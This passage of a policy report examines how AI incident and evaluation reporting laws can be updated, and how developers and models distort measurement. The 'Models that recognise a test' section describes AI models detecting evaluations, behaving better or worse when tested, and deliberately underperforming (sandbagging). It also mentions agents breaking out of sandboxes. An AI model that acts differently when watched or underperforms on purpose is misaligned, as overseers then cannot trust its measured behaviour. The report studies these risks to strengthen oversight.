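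| California, SB 53 | Definitions of the models and developers covered | Yearly, starting by January 1, 2027 | The legislature |
| EU AI Act | Compute threshold, and the list of documents that developers must keep | When necessary | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| EU Code of Practice | Detailed commitments, including reporting deadlines | As appropriate | The AI Office, with developers and other participants |

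The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's rulemaking authority as "narrow". Still, the bill sensibly requires officials to publish their decision and its basis after each review of the thresholds, even if they change nothing. However, it sets no schedule for reviewing the incident form, which is the part most likely to need frequent changes.

In California, the Department of Technology recommends changes, but the legislature must pass them. If the department proposes a new definition in January 2027 and the legislature passes it that autumn, the change will normally take effect in January 2028. This keeps elected members in control, though they may ignore the recommendations. New York's RAISE Act creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and the office's yearly reports would be a natural place to propose changes.

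The European Commission can use delegated acts to amend specified parts of a law without a new one. It can change the compute threshold this way, as well as the list of technical documents, which includes evaluation results. Either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Of the four, this power comes closest to what a collecting body needs. Its weakness is the phrase "when necessary", since a busy Commission can decide for years that no change is necessary.

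Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be able to replace a threshold's metric as well as update its value. Under the EU Act, the Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators to the compute threshold. Officials under the FRONTIER Act could change the threshold values but could not replace the metrics, which are compute, revenue and spending.

A threshold set in dollars can also change without a review. According to Broadband Breakfast, the AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. If the price of computing halves, a developer can use twice as many operations before the law applies. That increase would happen even if smaller models were becoming more dangerous.

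### Whether thresholds should only rise

The FRONTIER Act's upward-only rule is sensible because, as chips become cheaper, more companies will pass any fixed compute threshold, including some far behind the leaders. If the law is meant to follow the frontier, most changes to the threshold will have to be upward. Under the rule, officials also can't suddenly bring a small company under the law by lowering the threshold. Only Congress could do that, which may make members who worry about an expanding agency more willing to vote for the bill.

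As the example of Developer B showed, better methods let a company reach the same capability with less compute than the reporting threshold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. If it continues to halve every eight months, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in two years.

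Setting the reporting threshold too high is also harder to correct than setting it too low. If it is too low, some companies fill in forms that nobody needs until officials excuse them, but a threshold that is too high loses data the body may never recover. The rule could even discourage officials from raising the threshold when they should, because they could not lower it again if they were wrong.

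A better clause would let officials raise or lower the threshold within limits set by Congress, for example between 10^25 and 10^27. Newly covered companies could get 180 days' notice and start with the short return proposed earlier for models below the main threshold. This would keep most of the predictability while letting officials correct a mistake.

### The Paperwork Reduction Act

American law already sets expiry dates on individual data requests, which is an alternative to setting one on the body itself. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which Congress rewrote in 1995, a federal agency needs approval from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, before it asks ten or more people or companies identical questions within 12 months. The approval lasts at most three years.

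The agency first publishes the proposed form and takes comments for 60 days. It then sends the form to the Office and publishes a second notice, which gives the public another 30 days to comment. The Office has 60 days to decide. Including drafting and replies to comments, the process usually takes six to nine months. The government cannot penalise anyone for failing to answer a form that lacks a valid approval number, so a compulsory form effectively becomes voluntary if the agency forgets to renew its approval.

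Quarterly returns from every frontier developer would need approval, even though only a handful of companies build frontier models. The Office's regulations treat any reporting duty in a generally applicable rule as meeting the ten-respondent test, however few respondents there are. They also presume that questions sent to all or most of an industry reach ten or more respondents.

A one-off order to two or three developers probably would not need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which generally covers requests to ten or more people or companies. The Federal Trade Commission often limits its industry studies to fewer than ten companies. In September 2025, for example, it sent orders about companion chatbots to seven. An AI body that needed data quickly would have a similar reason to question only some developers, but it then could not make sound comparisons across the industry.

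The approval requirement also lets the White House block embarrassing questions. Under the Act, an independent agency run by a board or commission can override a refusal if a majority of its members vote to do so. Congress could give the collecting body a board and the same right, although after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president might be able to dismiss the members who voted to override.

A complete exemption would go too far, because it would remove the Act's useful requirements that agencies estimate how many hours a form will take and justify the form again every three years. A shorter procedure for changing an approved form, with 30 days for comments and no White House veto, would keep those requirements. In an emergency, the Act already lets an agency collect data for up to 180 days without the usual notices, if the Office agrees.

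### Crashes, cyberattacks and chemical releases

The road safety agency's Standing General Order shows how quickly a reporting duty can change. The agency issued it on June 29, 2021, under its existing investigative powers, so it did not need to write a regulation. It amended the order on August 5, 2021, and again in April 2023.

A third amendment, announced in April 2025, took effect that June. It gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and it removed the ten-day update, the kind of report that Cruise had left incomplete in 2023. Companies also no longer had to report driver-assistance crashes that involved a towed vehicle but no deployed airbag, serious injury or vulnerable road user. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 could therefore come from the new rules instead of safer cars. The agency could change the reporting requirements quickly, which helped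 it fix early problems, but it could also cut the data without the public comment that a regulation would have required.

Congress chose to set the reporting requirements for cyberattacks by regulation. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), signed on March 15, 2022, gave the cybersecurity agency CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA published its proposal in April 2024, estimating that it would cover about 316,000 organisations, and many commenters objected to its breadth. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology noted that the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

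Congress had exempted the CIRCIA rule from most of the Paperwork Reduction Act, so that act was not to blame for the delay. The larger mistake was to make the duty to report begin only when the final rule took effect, which meant that no reports were compulsory while the rule was delayed. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by putting the kinds of incident and the 72-hour deadline in the statute. An AI law should also include a short default form for developers to use until the body replaces it. The AI Kill Switch Act instead relies on the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, to issue rules within 90 days of enactment, a deadline that looks very optimistic given CIRCIA's history.

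The Chemical Safety Board took far longer, more than 29 years, to issue its reporting rule. Congress created the Board in November 1990 to investigate chemical accidents and told it to issue a regulation on reporting them. For lack of funding, the Board did not begin work until January 1998. It asked for ideas about a reporting rule in 2009 but did not finish one, and relied largely on news reports and notices to other agencies to learn of accidents. Several environmental groups and a researcher sued in 2017. In February 2019 a federal judge gave the Board 12 months to issue the rule, and it did so in February 2020. Companies now have eight hours to report a release that causes death, serious injury or substantial property damage.

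The Board evidently could write the rule in a year once a judge expected it. An AI statute should therefore set deadlines for the first rules and expressly let outsiders sue if the body misses them. It should also keep the first rules short, because a lawsuit that forces an agency to finish its rules doesn't give it the staff to write them.

### Changing a question without losing the series

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Until late 2025 it asked about use in producing goods or services, and about 10 percent said yes. It then asked about use in any business function, and about 18 percent said yes. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Most of the increase probably came from the change in wording, but the two figures alone don't show how much.

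To avoid this problem, an agency can ask the old and new questions together for a while and publish both sets of answers. It can then use the relationship between them to convert the older figures, which is called splicing. Suppose, for illustration, that the same businesses had given the 10 and 18 percent answers at the same time. The conversion factor would be:

18 ÷ 10 = 1.8

The Bureau's figure for September 2023 was 3.7 percent. Multiplying it by 1.8 gives 6.7 percent on the new basis. But if the new wording instead adds a fixed 8 points, because a certain group of businesses uses AI only in the office, the figure becomes 11.7 percent. A single period of overlap cannot show which method is right, so the two questions should run together for several periods, preferably while the answers are changing.

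Multiplication also fails for high figures, since 60 percent would become 108 percent. Multiplying the odds instead (the share saying yes divided by the share saying no) avoids this. The odds are 10/90 on the old question and 18/82 on the new one, so the new odds are about 1.98 times the old. An old figure of 60 percent, with odds of 1.5, would become about 75 percent. The same method suits many test scores, which also have a ceiling.

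Running old and new questions side by side can mislead if different people answer the two versions. Before the Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced a new household questionnaire in January 1994, it tried the questions on a separate sample for 18 months. The results suggested that the new questions would raise the unemployment rate by about half a percentage point. After the switch, the Bureau asked the separate sample the old questions for a few months. Later analysis found that the new questionnaire had made little difference to the overall rate, and that much of the gap came from the sample.

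With so few developers, the AI body can have all of them answer both the old and new forms for four quarters. It should not give the old form to three companies and the new form to another three, because nobody could then separate the effect of the wording from differences between the companies.

For evaluations, the body has an option that a business survey lacks. The Census Bureau cannot go back to 2023 and ask its new question, but a developer can run a new test on an old model, provided that it kept the exact version and the software around it. Five or six old models would give the body a spliced series within weeks. (How to replace the tasks inside a test is a matter for the section on tests that stay valid.)

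Incident counts are easier to correct when a definition becomes narrower. Analysts can remove the crashes that no longer qualify from the older road safety data, but they cannot recover the crashes that companies stopped reporting in June 2025. The body should therefore be quicker to change how it classifies incidents than to stop collecting the facts it uses to classify them. If the form records the harm, the level of access and the model's instructions separately, officials can recount old incidents whenever the definition changes.

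### A yearly cycle

The body could publish its proposed changes every January, take comments until March and have the new form ready by July. With annual reviews that each take six months, a question would be at most 18 months out of date. Over 18 months, the formula gives about 6-fold growth if d is 7 and about 23-fold growth if d is 4. An 18-month delay is much shorter than the 42 months calculated for the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, but still too long after a serious incident.

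For those cases, the director could add a few questions immediately, each of which would expire after 180 days unless it passed the ordinary review. On July 22, 2026, the day after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, the director could have used this power to ask every covered developer whether its sandboxes shared any storage that agents could write to, and whether it had searched its old transcripts for similar break-ins. Anthropic searched its own transcripts voluntarily, but no developer was required to. The expiry date matters because officials rarely remove questions they added in a crisis.

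The body also needs a way to drop routine questions. It could record each time it used a question in a publication, a warning or an investigation, and delete any question that went unused for two years unless officials gave a reason to keep it. They would usually have a reason to keep questions about rare disasters. Developers may answer "none" to a question about stolen model weights for years, and officials would still want to know when that changed. If Congress cut the budget, the body could also use the record to drop the least useful questions first. A small core of questions should stay fixed for at least three years, so that developers don't have to rebuild their reporting systems every year.

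The body should publish a short note with each change, giving the reason, the expected effect on the data series and the date of the next review. The note should also name whoever asked for the change, including any developer that wanted a question removed.

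## How developers and models distort what is measured

A developer that fails to get an awkward question removed may still make its answer look better without improving its model. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships in British monetary policy broke down once officials used them to steer the economy. AI developers may have similar reasons to push a score up or down directly, depending on the test. Customers and investors reward high scores for usefulness, while a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities may bring extra duties.

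Few of the methods require a lie.

| Method | Example | Could the developer's report still be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Training towards the test | Adding thousands of practice questions in the test's style | Yes |
| Leakage | The test's own questions turn up in the training data | Yes |
| Choosing the best run | Running a test 20 times and sending in the top score | Yes, if the form asks for only one score |
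| Testing another version | Testing a version tuned for the test and releasing a different one | Only if the report identifies the version |
| Reading definitions narrowly | Deciding that an agent was never out of control because staff could have switched it off | Arguably |
| Looking less hard for failures | Reviewing a tenth of the transcripts and reporting what turns up | Yes |

Penalties for false statements therefore do little against most of these methods unless the form also asks how the developer obtained its figures.

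### Training on the test

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 50 points above another should beat it about 57 percent of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) gave several versions of a model the same amount of training but varied the share of data that came from Chatbot Arena. The win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test that closely tracks Chatbot Arena's rankings, rose from 23.5 percent with no Chatbot Arena data to 49.9 percent when that data made up 70 percent of the mix. The benefits on other tasks were limited.

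Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the score is supposed to measure. The models did get better at pleasing the site's visitors, but most of the gain did not reflect better general ability. Developers also had unequal opportunities to make such gains. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 30 percent.

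Test questions can leak into training data because developers gather text from the web, where people post and discuss the questions. A model can then learn the answers without anyone intending it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) compared models' scores on a popular public set of problems with their scores on more than a thousand new problems written to match it. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the scores of many leading models barely dropped. Officials therefore can't correct for leakage by subtracting the same number of points from every model's score.

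### Picking the best version

Chatbot Arena let some companies test unreleased versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta in the period leading up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

To see how much luck alone could affect a leaderboard score, researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The gap was unsurprising because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, but a company free to hide the lower score would have gained four places without improving its model. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, privately testing 20 versions raised the expected best score by about 50 points.

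The first few tries bring most of the benefit. If scores are independent and follow the same bell curve, the best of 3 averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 averages 1.87, and the best of 27 about 2. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit of, for example, three private versions at a time. That limit alone would remove only a little over half of the advantage of testing 20. They also want the site to publish every score permanently, which would let readers see how many tries produced the winner.

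A company can also submit a version of its model for testing that it never releases. Meta advertised a high Arena rating for Llama 4 Maverick and stated in its announcement that the rating belonged to an experimental chat version. That version had ranked second, but the version people could download ranked around 32nd when Arena tested it.

### Finding fewer incidents

Developers want low incident counts, and one way to get them is to exploit the definition of an incident. In the early 2000s, English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe patients waiting in ambulances outside, where the four-hour clock had not yet started, until the hospital was confident of meeting the target.

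AI developers could find similar gaps. For instance, the AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for structured testing would give a company a reason to call more of its internal work a test.

Looking less carefully for problems is even easier, because it saves money. If the body asks what share of transcripts a company reviewed, it can identify one that reads only a tenth of them, but not one that reads them all carelessly. The careless company would look better than a rival that reads half of them well.

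### A simple model of gaming

A short calculation shows why a score can become less informative as more depends on it. Let a developer's true quality be q points, and let it add e points by gaming. Gaming costs e²/(2g), so each extra point costs more than the last, and a higher g means that the developer finds gaming easier. Each point on the published score brings a reward of w. The developer chooses e to maximise:

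w(q + e) − e²/(2g)

One more point of gaming brings in w and costs e/g. The developer stops when the two are equal, which gives:

e = wg

The published score is therefore q + wg. Suppose Developer A has a quality (q) of 70 and a g of 4, while Developer B has a quality of 66 and a g of 10. When w is 0.5, A scores 72 and B scores 71, so the better model comes first. When w is 1, A scores 74 and B scores 76.

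Across many developers, if quality and ease of gaming are unrelated, the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality is:

Var(q) ÷ (Var(q) + w²Var(g))

With a standard deviation of 10 for quality and 5 for ease of gaming, the variances are 100 and 25.

| Reward per point, w | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance due to quality | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

When the reward doubles from 1 to 2, half of the variation between developers reflects how easily they can game the test. If g averages 10, the same doubling also raises the average score by 10 points, so the published series would show progress where there was none. Because the formula squares w, the loss of information is the same when developers are rewarded for low scores.

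The model assumes that all developers value a point equally, that scores contain no random error, that nobody checks the scores, and that the reward has no effect on quality. The last assumption is the harshest, because if developers can also make real improvements, they will make some of them in response to a higher reward. This is the main argument for attaching any reward to a score.

The assumption that quality and ease of gaming are unrelated matters just as much. In the basic model, the share in the table equals the squared correlation between score and quality, which is 0.50 at w = 2. The share rises to 0.75 if better developers are also better at gaming, with a correlation of 0.5 between q and g. It falls to 0.25 if weaker developers are better at gaming, with a correlation of −0.5.

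If all developers find gaming equally easy, the variance in ease of gaming, Var(g), is zero and the scores still rank developers perfectly. Education Next describes the equivalent in schools, where if every school spends three weeks on test preparation, the scores still track true differences in achievement, but pupils lose three weeks. Equal inflation would also be a problem for a body that collects evaluation data, because it can push every developer over, or under, a fixed safety threshold.

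*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses a more general version, in which people differ both in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can game the measure. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about gaming ability and less about natural behaviour. Adding observers can also make the information worse for those who already had it. If only officials saw a score, w might be 1. Publishing it to customers and investors might raise w to 2, and the officials would then learn less from the same test. This drawback of openness should be weighed against the mistakes that outsiders catch.

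A follow-up paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), argues that a decision-maker should commit in advance to relying on manipulable data less than would otherwise seem best, because heavier reliance invites more manipulation. An agency that decided licences on one score would be doing the opposite. The agency could also design its tests so that developers are unsure how much each result counts. Ederer, Holden and Meyer find in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* that this kind of uncertainty can make people spread their effort more evenly.

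### Work that nobody measures

A score can do harm even when nobody games it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Higher pay for the measured tasks draws attention away from the rest, so a fixed wage can be better than a bonus even where good measures exist. One of their examples is teachers' pay, where critics of bonuses for test results feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

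Suppose a developer's safety team divides its time between training a model to refuse dangerous requests, which the body tests, and reading agents' logs, which the body can barely assess. If the reward for a high refusal score grows, the team spends more time on refusal training and less on the logs. The model then refuses more dangerous requests, and the score accurately reflects this, but an escaped agent is more likely to go unnoticed. The gaming model omits this cost because it includes only one kind of quality.

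Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. For an AI company, that would mean keeping log reviewers in a team whose pay and promotion do not depend on test scores.

### Teachers who cheated in Chicago

Good evidence on outright cheating is rare because cheats hide it. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) got around this by analysing every answer that Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on a yearly test from 1993 to 2000. They looked for classes with two signs of cheating by a teacher or administrator. The first was a jump in scores followed by unusually little progress the next year. The second was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

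If 5 percent of honest classes show each sign and the signs are unrelated, only 0.25 percent should show both by chance. Jacob and Levitt treated the excess over that rate as cheating and estimated that cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms a year, or roughly 200. When they shuffled pupils at random into imaginary classes and applied the same method, they found no cheating.

In 1996 the city began threatening schools with probation for low reading scores and requiring pupils in some grades to reach a minimum score to move up. Cheating then rose sharply in classes with many low-achieving pupils but not in average or stronger ones. The gaming model would predict this pattern if w rose mainly for classes at risk of missing the cutoffs. Cheating was also most common in third grade, the only grade in which teachers could give the test to their own pupils, much as most AI developers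 test their own models.

A later experiment supports the method. Jacob and Levitt's *Catching Cheating Teachers* reports that the schools retested more than 100 classrooms in spring 2002. Scores fell sharply in the classes the method had flagged for likely cheating, while randomly chosen classes kept their gains.

The statistical method does not carry over to AI, because a search for excess cases needs data from thousands of classrooms and there are only a handful of frontier developers. The lesson about cutoffs probably still applies, since a company whose model scores just below a threshold for costly safeguards has the strongest reason to stop looking for ways to improve its score.

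### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars controlled their emissions properly only during official tests because engineers had written software to detect the tests. An AI model, by contrast, may learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and may then behave differently when tested. Its developer can then report every result honestly and still give the body a misleading figure.

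A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave better because it expects someone to grade it, or worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) revised the method in *EvalDetectBench* and applied it to newer models. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether somebody was likely to use the answer or to score it. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between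 0.76 and 0.89.

The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. Part of this improvement may reflect model size rather than release date, because the Anthropic series runs from Haiku, a small model, to Opus, a much larger one. Small differences between models also mean little. Using the same questions for every model lowered some results by up to 0.08, and about 11 percent of the variation in the ratings of real transcripts was due to which model wrote them.

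Li and colleagues measured whether models recognise a test when asked, which is different from noticing one unprompted or acting on it. They treat their figures as an upper limit on what models would notice by themselves if the models answer honestly, which nobody has verified. They also cite several experiments as separate evidence that recognition affects behaviour. When researchers altered the internal signals linked to awareness of a test, the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that such awareness has already influenced the results of tests of models' conduct. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI.

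Reading a model's written reasoning is only a partial way to detect whether it recognises a test. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20 percent of cases early in training and 80 percent later. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence that it did not.

A second calculation shows what this could do to a published trend. Suppose a model recognises a share r of tests and breaks a rule in a fraction u of those. In the other tests it breaks the rule as often as in real use, a fraction v. The measured rate is:

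m = ru + (1 − r)v

Suppose a model misbehaves 10 percent of the time in real use and in tests it does not recognise, but 1 percent of the time in tests it does recognise. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2.8 percent. If its successor recognises 95 percent, the measured rate falls to 1.45 percent, even though the successor behaves just as badly in real use.

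Officials who knew r and u could calculate v, but a small error in r would change the result a lot. If they believed that the successor recognised 90 percent of tests when it actually recognised 95 percent, they would calculate a true rate of 5.5 percent instead of 10 percent. Such errors matter more as models get better at recognising tests. EvalDetectBench doesn't supply r, because it measures how well models sort transcripts when asked to.

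### A simulated market

Dave and colleagues built a simulated AI market because nobody can rerun the real one with one testing rule changed. Six developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds, while a tester, a regulator, a news outlet and four kinds of funder react to the results. Developers differ in six abilities, including coding, knowledge and safety, and gradually learn which abilities each of the 13 benchmarks rewards. The simulation measures distortion as the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that benchmark best matches. Language models make the developers' decisions in some runs, and fixed rules make them in others.

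The main experiment compared public benchmarks with hidden ones. In the runs with language models, hiding the benchmarks narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 and widened it on the three covering instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The public clinical benchmark mainly rewarded knowledge, but the hidden version gave more credit to general reasoning, where developers had already invested heavily. The developers' scores rose even though clinical customers were no better served.

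This result is weaker evidence about secrecy than it first appears, because the researchers also set the simulation's hidden benchmark to score a somewhat different mix of abilities. When they hid a benchmark but kept the mix the same, the consistent pattern disappeared. In the runs with fixed rules, the new scoring formula accounted for at least 93 percent of the change, and developers' responses accounted for very little. The simulation also doesn't separate leakage from other differences between public and hidden tests. It does illustrate the risk that a secret replacement for a compromised test will measure something else without anyone noticing.

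A smaller experiment let developers pay for early information about new benchmarks and for up to ten attempts per round, of which only the best counted. In both runs with language models, the gap widened slightly. Market concentration fell in those runs but tended to rise in 30 runs with fixed rules, so even the direction of that effect is uncertain. Dave and colleagues have outlined but not run experiments on compulsory disclosure and on audits of developers' safety promises, the two that matter most for a collecting body.

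### When rivals make it worse, and when they help

Competition encourages gaming most when a small lead brings a large reward. An extra point changes nothing for a model that is 20 points ahead, but it may decide who gets the business when five models are within two points of each other and customers choose whichever comes first. In November 2024, a Google model reached the top of Chatbot Arena on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a new Google version retook the lead the next day. Singh and colleagues think such quick reversals are unlikely unless companies are testing several versions at once.

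Competition between testers can do similar damage if the companies being tested choose the tester. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would have the same incentive to be lenient, since developers would select and pay them.

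Rivals can also expose gaming if they can repeat the measurement, would gain from correcting it and have nothing similar to hide. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had several co-authors at Cohere, a developer with its own models on Chatbot Arena. They noticed that the site seemed to show one of their models less often than its competitors, and asked the organisers about it in November 2024. They learned about the private testing during those discussions, then analysed two million comparisons involving 243 models.

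Cohere had a commercial interest in the outcome, and some of the paper's recommendations would benefit companies like it. But the paper discloses that Cohere submitted models, and the test with identical copies does not depend on anyone's motives. An academic group would have found that test harder to run, because mainly companies seem to have known about the site's private testing.

Scrutiny by rivals has limits in an industry with so few leading companies. If all of them report only their best runs, none has much reason to complain. Rivals also see only what a company releases. They can rerun a test on a public model and challenge an inflated score, but they cannot read another developer's transcripts, so they cannot tell whether a low incident count reflects safe models or careless reviewers.

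## Designing tests that stay valid

Rivals can expose some gaming after it happens, but the body can also design tests that are harder to game. Suppose it wants to know how well models break into software. The cheapest test is a fixed list of 100 public tasks, which anyone can check for mistakes. Officials would probably learn little from it after a year or two, because developers could train on the tasks and models could learn to recognise them.

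### Secret, random and short-lived tasks

If the body keeps its test tasks secret, developers cannot train on them and models cannot pick up the answers from the web. But secrecy also hides mistakes. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that about 6.5 percent of that public test's questions contain errors, including more than half of the virology questions they checked. They could find these errors because anyone can read the questions, whereas a secret test needs paid outside reviewers. Tasks also become less secret with use, because testing a model on its developer's servers means sending the tasks there, and the developer could keep a copy even if it promised not to.

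A large bank of tasks limits the damage from leaks. Suppose the body draws 100 tasks at random for each test from a bank of 2,000, and a developer has obtained 100 of the tasks in the bank. On average, 5 leaked tasks will appear in each test. A model that passes every leaked task and half of the others would score about 52.5 percent, compared with 50 percent without the leak. If the test consisted only of the 100 leaked tasks, the model would score 100 percent. The main cost is writing the tasks. At 20 hours of expert time per task and $100 an hour, the bank would cost $4 million, or two-fifths of the yearly budget reported for the US government's testing centre. Random draws also vary in difficulty, so the body should sort tasks into difficulty bands and draw a fixed number from each.

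Leaks accumulate, so each task needs an expiry date. Retiring a quarter of the bank every year would mean writing 500 new tasks, which would cost $1 million at the same rate. The body could publish the retired tasks, which would let outsiders look for mistakes and show developers what to expect.

None of this helps if the method itself has a weakness, such as a scorer that accepts the right answer however the model obtained it. To guard against such weaknesses, the body needs several tests of the same property. For example, it could ask models to find known flaws in real programs, and also have human experts attack a practice network with and without a model's help. A trick that raises one score is unlikely to raise them all. However, several tests cost more than one, and if the scores conflict, officials know that something is wrong but not which score to believe.

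The choice of tests also affects what developers work on. In the fixed-rule runs of Dave and colleagues' simulated market, hiding the clinical and legal benchmarks never made their scores more misleading if the opening set included a specialist-knowledge benchmark. Presumably, that benchmark had led developers to invest more in knowledge.

Unannounced tests stop a developer from preparing a special version or tightening its safeguards for test week. The Federal Reserve has a similar problem when it applies a hypothetical market crash to the securities a bank held on a particular date, because a bank that knew the details beforehand could buy temporary protection and drop it the next day. *A Case for Full Model, Scenario and Results Transparency* (Guynn, 2019) argues that the Fed's tests should otherwise be completely open, but accepts keeping these details secret until the date has passed.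 For AI developers, surprise tests would interrupt other work, and a company tested in December would have had longer to improve than one tested in June. Testing every company on a randomly chosen day within the same four weeks would reduce that difference.

### Linking one version to the next

When the body replaces tasks, this year's score no longer means the same as last year's. To connect them, it can keep some tasks, called anchors, in both versions. Exam boards do this with item-response theory. In its simplest form, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance that a model of ability a passes a task of difficulty b is:

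P = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b)))

A model has a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, 73 percent when its ability is one unit higher and 88 percent when its ability is two units higher. The table shows one model with an ability of 1 taking two versions of a test.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 20 anchors | Difficulty 0; passes 73% | Difficulty 0; passes 73% |
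| 80 other tasks | Difficulty 0; passes 73% | Difficulty 1; passes 50% |
| Total score | 73% | 55% |

The score falls by 18 points although the model has not changed. Officials see only the pass rates for the new tasks, not their difficulty, but they can turn the formula round:

a − b = ln(P/(1 − P))

On the anchors, ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1, so the model's ability is still 1. On the new tasks, ln(0.5/0.5) is 0, so their difficulty equals the model's ability and is one unit higher than that of the old tasks. A second model that passes 73 percent of the new tasks therefore has an ability of 2 and would have passed about 88 percent of the old version.

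Twenty anchors and one model are too few in practice, because the margin of error on the estimated difficulty would be about 1.1 units, larger than the change the estimate is supposed to detect. Six similar models would reduce the margin to about 0.4. The formula also assumes that a single ability explains every result, which is doubtful for a test that mixes skills such as reading code and planning an attack.

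The anchors must be given under the same conditions each time. In 1986, the national survey of American pupils showed a sharp drop in reading scores at ages 9 and 17. Researchers later gave the old and new booklets to comparable groups and found that much of the drop came from changes to the booklets and their timing, even though many of the questions were the same. An AI body could make the same mistake by running its anchors in a new harness.

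### What leaked tasks do to the figures

A body that uses both public and secret tasks can look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on the two sets. Suppose a new model passes 82 percent of the public tasks and 70 percent of the secret ones. The secret tasks may be harder, so the body also tests an old model that finished training before the public tasks appeared. The old model passes 61 percent of the public tasks and 58 percent of the secret ones, a 3-point gap that cannot come from leakage. That leaves about 9 points of the new model's 12-point gap unexplained.

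A nine-point gap between the two scores could still be luck, because with 200 tasks in each set the margin of error might be as large as 13 points. With 1,000 tasks in each, it would be at most about 6. The comparison would also fail to detect a developer that practised on thousands of similar tasks, because that raises both scores. The two sets must test the same mix of skills, because a different mix can change the scores even if no tasks have leaked, as it did in the simulation by Dave and colleagues.

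Leaked anchors are worse than other leaked tasks because they distort the results of developers that never saw them. Suppose the model in the earlier table has memorised 10 of the 20 anchors. It passes about 87 percent of them, so officials estimate its ability at about 1.9 instead of 1. Since it still passes half of the new tasks, they conclude that those tasks also have a difficulty of about 1.9. If they set the scale from this model alone, they will overrate every other model on the new tasks by about 0.9. The published series would show ability jumping across the whole industry even if no model had improved.

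The body can track each anchor's difficulty separately, because a leaked anchor will become easier while the rest stay the same. It can also estimate the difficulty of new tasks by running them on stored models that are too old to have seen the leak, as long as those models can pass some of the tasks.

### Whether developers should know how officials will judge them

Secret tests may be unfair to the companies that take them, a complaint American banks have made to the Federal Reserve for years. Each year the Fed estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and a bank with a bad result has to hold more capital. The Fed makes these estimates with 21 component models, and it long withheld many of their details.

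Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse when a regulator should hide its model. In their version, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only its model's rough estimate and passes the bank if that estimate is high enough. If the regulator reveals that the asset will pass, the bank buys it even when it knows the asset is dangerous. If the regulator keeps quiet, the bank has to weigh the gain from passing, u, against the cost of failing, c. With a chance q of passing, it buys only if:

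qu > (1 − q)c, which means q > c/(u + c)

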